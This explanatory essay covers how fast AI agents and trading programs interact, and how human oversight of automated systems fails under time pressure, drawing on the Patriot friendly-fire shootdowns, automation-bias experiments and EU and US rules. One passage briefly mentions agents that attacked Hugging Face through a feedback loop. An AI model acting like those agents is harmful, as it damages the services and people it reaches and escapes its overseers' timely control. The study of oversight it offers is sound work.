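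Specialised chips already generate text much faster than the figures above. The chipmaker Cerebras runs GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at up to 750 tokens a second for selected customers, according to the company's post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). At that speed, a 200-token reply takes about a quarter of a second. Reasoning speeds up as well. If GPT-6 Astra spends its 200 seconds at the maximum setting entirely on reasoning, at 50 tokens a second, it generates about 10,000 tokens. At 750 tokens a second, that would take 13 seconds, not much longer than the medium setting takes now.

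Speculative decoding also speeds up writing. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. The large model therefore needs fewer passes to produce the same text, and the small model's predictions take little compute. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) simulated running the small model on a chip designed by their start-up, Exstill, and estimated that this would speed up large models by as much as 6.6 times.

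A model also has to process its input before it generates any output. Cerebras and Nvidia are combining their systems so that Nvidia's chips process the input and Cerebras's generate the output. Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud* reports that Cerebras is aiming for 3,000 tokens a second with another company, Gimlet Labs. Nobody has published a measured speed for that project.

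The time agents spend waiting for tools limits how much a faster model can speed them up. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took between 13% and 48% of an agent's total time, depending on the task and the software around the model. A model that wrote instantly would therefore make an agent about twice as fast at the high end of that range and nearly eight times as fast at the low end. In the programmers' records, tools took 59% of the time, so an instant model would shorten the average step only from 28 seconds to 17. The typical step would speed up far more, because its tool takes a tenth of a second and the model causes nearly all the delay. Two agents that only exchange messages would not have to wait for tools.

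Faster service also costs more, because providers save money by having many users share a chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the effect of sharing with a small model on an Nvidia B300, a current data-centre processor. With one user, each token took 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules of energy. With 16 users, each user waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, but a token took 347 millijoules, about a third as much energy.

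The published figures cover only writing speed. Timing complete steps on a service like Cerebras's, with ordinary tools attached, would show how much of the fifteenfold gain reaches the user.

### Small models trained from large ones

A small model needs less computation per token. Developers can train one on the output of a larger model, a method called distillation, and then specialise it for one kind of work. Manohararajah and Thangarasa did this for customer service, and replayed eight completed cases to compare hardware. Their agent wrote an average of 1,145 tokens per turn, 86% of them reasoning. An Nvidia processor would need 2.46 seconds to write a turn, while a chip that Exstill has designed would need 57 milliseconds.

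At that speed, two agents could complete an exchange in 114 milliseconds, while people take about 131 milliseconds just to detect an expected flash, before they begin to move a finger.

Nobody has built the chip, so its speed is estimated from simulations of its circuits. The 57-millisecond estimate covers only the time to write, not the time to read the conversation, run tools or send messages over a network. It is also for a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while a model with 4 billion wrote the eight cases. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that better-tuned software on the Nvidia processor would narrow the gap by about half.

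The models' limited ability is a more lasting obstacle. On a public test of customer-service tasks, the larger of the two models completed 67% overall, more than any of the eight open models of similar size that the company tested. In banking, where the agent first had to find the right documents among 698, it completed 11%. None of the other small models scored above 19%, which is too low to be of much use to a bank, however fast the model.

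The chip is fast because it stores the model and its conversations beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, but this limits how long a conversation it can hold. The published speeds assume about 16,000 tokens. One of the banking cases reached 68,000, and the typical programming step that Zhu and colleagues recorded had a history of about 119,000. Agents with short, repetitive jobs, such as confirming a price or checking an address, are therefore the most likely to reach subsecond exchanges. An independent test of a finished chip on whole tasks would settle how fast it is. Whether that speed matters will depend on how much work customers give to models this small.

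### Slow models that write fast code

The fastest trading systems use no language model. The record time between receiving the last bit of market data needed for a decision and sending the first bit of the order is 13.9 nanoseconds. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who have an interest in selling fast language models, write that such models "are not candidates for that loop". *Agentic Trading* (2026) puts the delay of even light language models at hundreds of milliseconds. For decisions that can't wait, trading systems use fixed rules, precomputed tables, or neural networks that often have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

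A language model can still influence those decisions by writing the rules or changing their settings. If a model takes four minutes to revise a program that can act every 10 microseconds, the program can act 24 million times between revisions. Programs would respond to one another in microseconds, as they do now, while the models revising them would take minutes to respond.

This approach needs no new hardware, but the model can no more respond during a fast event than a person can. Ambac's 25-millisecond fall would have ended long before any model had read about it. Because the model replaces the human programmer, programs would interact at high speed much as they do today, but they could change far more often. Someone revising a trading program by hand might release a new version every few weeks. A model could release nearly a hundred in a trading day of six and a half hours, and each release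 could introduce the kind of error that ruined Knight Capital.

Testing is the main limit on how often a firm can change its trading code. A firm that tests each new version for an hour can release only six in a trading day, and a firm that skips the tests risks its capital. Tests on past prices also can't show how rivals' programs will respond to the new version. Regulators could find out how far firms have automated these changes by asking them who or what wrote each one and how long they waited before using it.

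### Shops, markets and a social network for agents

Few agents yet trade or pay without a person's approval. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026). Shoppers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations, and people still made the purchases, though technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that step. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but it warned that the risk could grow quickly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

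When a person has to confirm a purchase, the agent's speed hardly affects how long the purchase takes. An agent may compare a hundred hotels in a minute, but the booking isn't made until its owner looks at the phone and confirms. Payment companies could track changes in this by recording what share of agents' purchases go through without confirmation and how long each purchase takes from offer to payment.

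Trading agents built by academic researchers are slow even when no person has to approve their decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 systems based on language models. The most widely used, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision, partly because several models consult one another. High-frequency trading takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, according to the same paper. The language-model agents could still trade on a company's annual report, where a few minutes may not matter.

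Agents interact most freely on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) studied 223,316 comments from the site's first week. Only 9.6% received a direct reply, but half of those replies came within 4.55 seconds and 88% within 30 seconds. GPT-6 Astra would take longer than 4.55 seconds to write a 150-word reply, though a smaller model could easily write a short remark in less time. Eziz cautions that the speed may also reflect how owners schedule their agents. If a program posts many comments in one batch, a comment and its reply can appear seconds apart without either agent having waited for the other.

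Agents on Moltbook replied quickly in its first week, but their conversations died out almost immediately. A comment made directly on a post drew 0.15 replies on average, and each of those drew 0.008, so the growth factor of the feedback loop was far below one. Only 1% of the pairs of accounts that interacted replied to each other. On technical subjects, agents answered 1.7% of comments, and the median reply took 104 seconds. This is a good example of low latency without amplification, though the agents had little reason to continue a conversation, since nobody gained or lost anything by it.

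*Form Without Function* (2026) covers a larger sample of about 1.3 million Moltbook posts. Some 60% received no comment. Among the rest, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds, and a tenth of first comments came within six seconds. The paper argues that these times are too short for reading and writing, and infers that automated responders were at work. The speed is convincing evidence against human authors, but a language model can read a post and write a comment in six seconds, so speed alone can't show whether the agents processed the posts they answered. Records of when each agent started running and what text its model received would show whether the quick replies were real responses.

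### Why agents may speed up

Breeden expects finance to become a system that "operates more autonomously, at scale and speed". Competition is the most obvious reason to expect this. In share trading, firms kept buying faster connections because whoever was second got nothing, and agents could face similar races. If a shop mistakenly lists a laptop at a tenth of its price, the first few agents to order will get one at that price and the rest will find it sold out. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which a language model traded in a simulated high-frequency market. It took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision, and its results improved as it got faster, even when its decisions got somewhat worse.

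Removing approvals could save more time than faster chips. Zhu and colleagues found that an average programming session lasted 1.8 hours, counting any pause longer than an hour as one hour. People took about 1.2 hours of that, tools 23 minutes and the model 16. A model that wrote instantly would shorten the session by about 15%, whereas an agent that never waited for its user would finish in 40 minutes. Dropping approvals alone would save less, because users spent much of the 1.2 hours reading, typing or away. Still, Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything that agents do.

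*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats feedback loops between agents and competitive pressure as two of the main sources of risk. Its argument supports the expectation that many agents will soon interact, but it doesn't require them to do so within milliseconds, because a feedback loop can do harm over hours, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

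### Why they may not

Language models give better answers when they reason for longer. In the table of GPT-6 Astra's settings, moving from low to medium adds nine points to the score and under three seconds of delay. Moving from medium to maximum adds only five points and more than three minutes. An agent negotiating a £20 order has no reason to wait for those five points, but one reviewing a £20 million contract probably does. When chips get faster, some customers will use the gain for more reasoning and wait as long as before.

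So far models seem to be getting both faster and better at completing tasks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra finishes a set of computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completes more of them. These are the company's own figures, based on simulated delays. If somebody repeated Zhu and colleagues' recordings in 2027, a fall in the median response time from 4.9 seconds to one second would mean that customers were using faster models to speed up their agents. If the time stayed the same while models wrote many more tokens per step, customers would be using the extra speed for longer reasoning.

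Rapid exchanges are also expensive. An average step in the same recordings cost $0.11 at list prices, so an agent working without a break would cost about $14 an hour. Two agents that took ten such steps a second between them would cost nearly $4,000 an hour. The recorded steps involved long histories, so a short negotiation would be cheaper. If prices fell a hundredfold, the two agents would cost $40 an hour, which a trading firm might pay, but hardly anyone would pay that to have groceries ordered.

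Breeden also says nobody has settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or falls for a fraud, or how a customer should authorise a series of purchases in advance. If banks have to refund such purchases, they will want customers to confirm them, and agents will be able to buy only as fast as customers respond. If customers bear the loss, merchants will have less reason to slow purchases down, though fewer people may trust an agent with their money. The rules for disputed payments, and the number of purchases that still need confirmation a year after those rules take effect, would show how much liability slows agents down.

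Finally, many tasks gain nothing from a quicker exchange. A parcel still takes a day to arrive, and a hotel room booked in 50 milliseconds is no better than one booked in 50 seconds. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that extra speed is wasted once a customer-support agent answers faster than the customer can read. It would help to know which industries buy the premium fast services. If many buyers outside finance pay for them, speed is worth more than these examples suggest.

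For the next few years, most exchanges between language-model agents will probably take seconds, and faster ones will appear first where acting slightly sooner makes money and the task is simple enough for a small model. Where microseconds matter, conventional programs will keep doing the trading, whether people or language models write them.

### Whether agents would crowd into the same trades

In Johnson and Zhao's market model, programs that take in more information crowd less because they have more strategies to choose from. Language models read news and company accounts as well as prices, but they may still crowd if a thousand firms rent the same model, show it the same headline and get much the same advice.

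A small tendency to agree is enough to matter. Suppose that 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share. If they choose independently, the difference between buyers and sellers has a standard deviation of about 32. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, it is

√(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × ρ)

If ρ is 0.04, which would be hard to notice between two traders, the result is about 202. That is as large as the swing in the earlier example of a crowded market, where 1,000 agents shared 16 simple strategies.

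Instructions may make copies of one model behave differently. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market kept consistently to their assigned strategies, so firms with different aims could get different behaviour from the same model. But an earlier study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, which Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite, found that a language model's reading of headlines predicted the first movement of share prices on about 90% of days, and that the profits from trading on it shrank as more traders used such models. Crowding into the same trades could explain the decline, although ordinary competition between traders with different models would also reduce profits.

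BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The experiment compares simulated fund managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The announcement gives no results and no time scale, and fund managers have little need to act within a second, so the project will probably show more about crowding than about speed.

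Researchers could test directly whether language-model agents trade alike by giving copies of one model, and models from several companies, the same news and the instructions that real firms use, and measuring the correlation between their orders. If copies of one model agree much more often than models from different companies do, regulators would have a reason to find out how many trading firms rent the same model.

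## What people can still oversee when there are only seconds

Language-model agents usually answer one another within seconds or minutes, and trading programs within microseconds. People can still control such systems, but how they do so depends on how long they have before the damage becomes permanent. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft with trained crews at the controls, and the inquiries that followed are among the most detailed accounts of how such control fails.

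### The time budget

A person can stop a failing system in time only if the intervention time, from detecting the fault to the response taking effect, is shorter than the time before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose a fault does irreversible harm after 60 seconds. An alarm sounds after 5 seconds, the operator takes 20 to work out what it means and 10 to choose a response, and the stop command takes another 5 to work, for a total of 40 seconds. If the operator first has to spend 30 seconds calling a colleague, the system stops 10 seconds too late.

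The operator can still be too late even if the average total time fits the budget. If the total averages 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the times follow a bell curve, the operator will be too late in about one in eleven emergencies.

Engineers distinguish arrangements for human control by what happens when nobody acts.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | When a person must act | Typical failure |
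|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Nothing happens | Before each action | People approve without checking, or approve too late |
| Human on the loop | The system goes ahead | Before the action becomes irreversible | People notice the problem too late |
| Limits set in advance | The system runs until it reaches a limit | Before the system starts | Designers did not foresee the situation |

Requiring approval is safe when the harm would come from the system's own action, such as an agent buying the wrong thing, because a delay does little harm, but it is dangerous when the harm comes from outside. Air defence involves both risks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that having a person in the process makes a missile less likely to hit its target in time, but can also prevent a wrongful shootdown. Trading halts, protective relays on power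 grids and filters against computer worms rely on limits set in advance, because nobody could complete the four steps in time.

### One minute over Kuwait

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years.

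At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded identification request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

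The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and because it sent no identification signal. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

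The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved two lives, but the crew couldn't know that, and if the symbol had been correct, they might have died by waiting.

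American investigators also found that the crew had followed its procedures. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they blamed the failed identification equipment and found no negligence. The British inquiry listed about eight contributing factors. That list is more useful for preventing another accident, because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft but would not have changed the broad criteria or the training.

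### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a chance to check each target before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley writes that the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, killing Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18.

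Hawley says there was no ballistic missile. Radar interference had created a false track, and the Patriot missile, which uses its own sensor to search for a target as it approaches, found White's aircraft instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that the pulses of Patriot radars could produce false tracks when the radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

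This may explain a puzzling detail in the official summary, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports. One battery identified a missile, and seconds later a second battery did too, which made everyone more confident. But if interference between the radars caused the false track, the second report was not independent evidence. The summary also says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley says the officer did not intend to fire. In Hawley's version, the extra safeguard failed because the person responsible for it misunderstood or forgot which mode the batteries were in.

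### A rare error among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

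American Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. (*Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12 engagements because it includes an American F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.) The two wrongful engagements came in 41,000 sorties, or only one per 20,500, but they were a large share of the total because real targets were so rare. For only 1% of engagements to be wrongful, with the same nine enemy missiles to shoot at, the error rate would have had to be below one in 450,000 sorties.

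The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. The system was right so often that crews had little chance to learn caution from experience. An Army general asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

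Earlier choices made the crews' task harder. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the causes back to designers who automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without checking that they could handle it. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills, didn't cover this. Army investigators concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly system. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying too much on automation, so he may be inclined to see the accidents as proof that he was right, but the Board and the British inquiry also criticised the training.

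More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner four minutes after it appeared on their radar, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the computers the Patriot crews trusted, the ship's Aegis combat system was correct. It showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. According to *Machine Failing*, the display gave altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat. An engineer had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

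### Experiments on trust and on taking back control

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system didn't alert them, from errors of commission, when they follow bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments for them. When the computer missed a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When it gave wrong advice, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and they had been told the instruments were always accurate. The exact rates may not apply to professional crews, since the students had little at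 stake.

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 trained pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft, and the pilots had to work out quickly where it was and how to respond. Nine had no help, nine saw a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine saw instructions on what to do. Correct information from either display improved their flying. Wrong information made them do worse than pilots without help, especially when it came as instructions. A system that shows its evidence may therefore be safer than one that recommends an action, at least when it is sometimes wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check the system's conclusions against, because their screen showed those conclusions as what MIT Technology Review called "icons".

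People also need time to take back control. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume driving when there was no emergency. Drivers who had only been watching the road took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. Those who had been reading took 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of 6.1, so a system that allowed 6 seconds would give about half of them too little time. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Air defence is a different task, but as an illustration, a Patriot operator who took that long to regain a clear picture of the airspace would use up most of the one minute available.

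Tesla's driver-assistance system shows similar problems outside the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues report that American regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add warnings and checks on drivers' attention, and four months later the regulator opened an investigation into the update. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, told Breaking Defense that it is hard to expect drivers to watch constantly for mistakes after they have seen a system drive well.

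### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. This works if they have time to notice and interpret a problem, as when an official reviews a decision on someone's benefits. Under the Act, oversight should fit the risk and the system's autonomy, but there is no minimum response time. A stop button could therefore meet the legal requirement more easily than it could help someone with half a second to press it. The Act doesn't cover military systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading.

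EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. The firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. At the average rate of Knight Capital's 2012 failure, a firm would make about 7,500 trades and build up $12 million of unwanted positions in that time, and cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. The rules also require automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff turns it back on. The throttle would probably have stopped a fault like Knight's without anyone having to understand it. Neither the kill function nor the throttle stops a market-wide fall, and cancelling one firm's buy orders may make such a fall worse.

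The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so operators must have enough time to act. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption is reasonable, since a defence that waits for permission may be useless, but it covers the situations in which supervisors have the least time. Hawley writes that an earlier requirement, "positive human control", often meant little more than having somebody at the control station.

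Financial regulators are starting to say openly that human approval of each action can't be the main safeguard. Breeden of the Bank of England said in her speech of 30 June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that finance may need market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and better rules on who is accountable. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the main economies, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Good practice within each firm would help with a failure like Knight's, but would do less about many firms' agents reacting to the same news, a pattern no single firm can see.

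### Flash wars, prior limits and deliberate delay

Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", most fully in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Rival armies would each let machines respond on their own, because waiting for a person could mean losing. Neither could test its machines against the other's, since both keep them secret. One machine's mistake could look like an attack, and the fighting could escalate before commanders understood what had started it. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone, and they cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, but nobody can halt a war for all sides or undo its damage.

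Suppose each side's weapons answer every shot with 1.5 shots on average, five seconds later. A single mistaken shot would lead to about 58 shots in the tenth reply, after 50 seconds. If they answered with half a shot on average, the exchange would die out. The danger therefore depends as much on what the weapons are programmed to do as on how fast they do it. Weapons that strike back at launchers give an opponent's machines much more to respond to than weapons that only destroy incoming missiles. No flash war has happened, and the F-16 pilot's shot at the Patriot battery resembles one only loosely at most, since he made the decision himself. Keeping a person in every decision to strike would reduce the risk, but a country that did so alone might lose to a faster opponent, and it would be hard to check whether others had done the same.

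Others reply that commanders have always exercised control mainly by deciding beforehand where, when and against what a weapon may be used. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that systems such as Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles, have for decades been able to select and attack targets on their own under defined conditions. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and wants certification before contracts are awarded. The *Vincennes* display supports this, since by 1988 the crew could not have added the missing indicator to the screen, however careful they were. But designers then have to foresee the situation. People also set Patriot's classification criteria in advance, and those criteria were wrong for Iraq. Certification would help only if testers tried such cases, including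 several systems operating near one another.

A third group would slow some decisions down until people can make them. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than the handful it showed. He had a few minutes, which was enough time to use knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system. A similar delay would probably have saved the Tornado's crew. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so according to Hawley the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

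Delay makes most sense where a wrong action is irreversible and waiting does little harm, as with many large payments and most decisions to attack. Where waiting can be fatal, as in missile defence, people have to rely mostly on limits, which should be tighter when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. Automatic fire could be reserved for times when commanders expect a massed attack, the case Hawley thinks justifies it. Commanders would still have to recognise in time that such an attack was coming.

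Where people keep a role, their employers can measure how useful they are by mixing false alarms into ordinary work without warning and counting how many the operators reject. The Defense Science Board recommended including similar surprises in Patriot training. If a crew handles 60 such tests without a mistake, its employer can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 5% of similar cases wrong. A crew that stays together for a year would need more than one test a week to reach 60. Hawley found that Patriot crews did not stay in the job long enough to become fully proficient.
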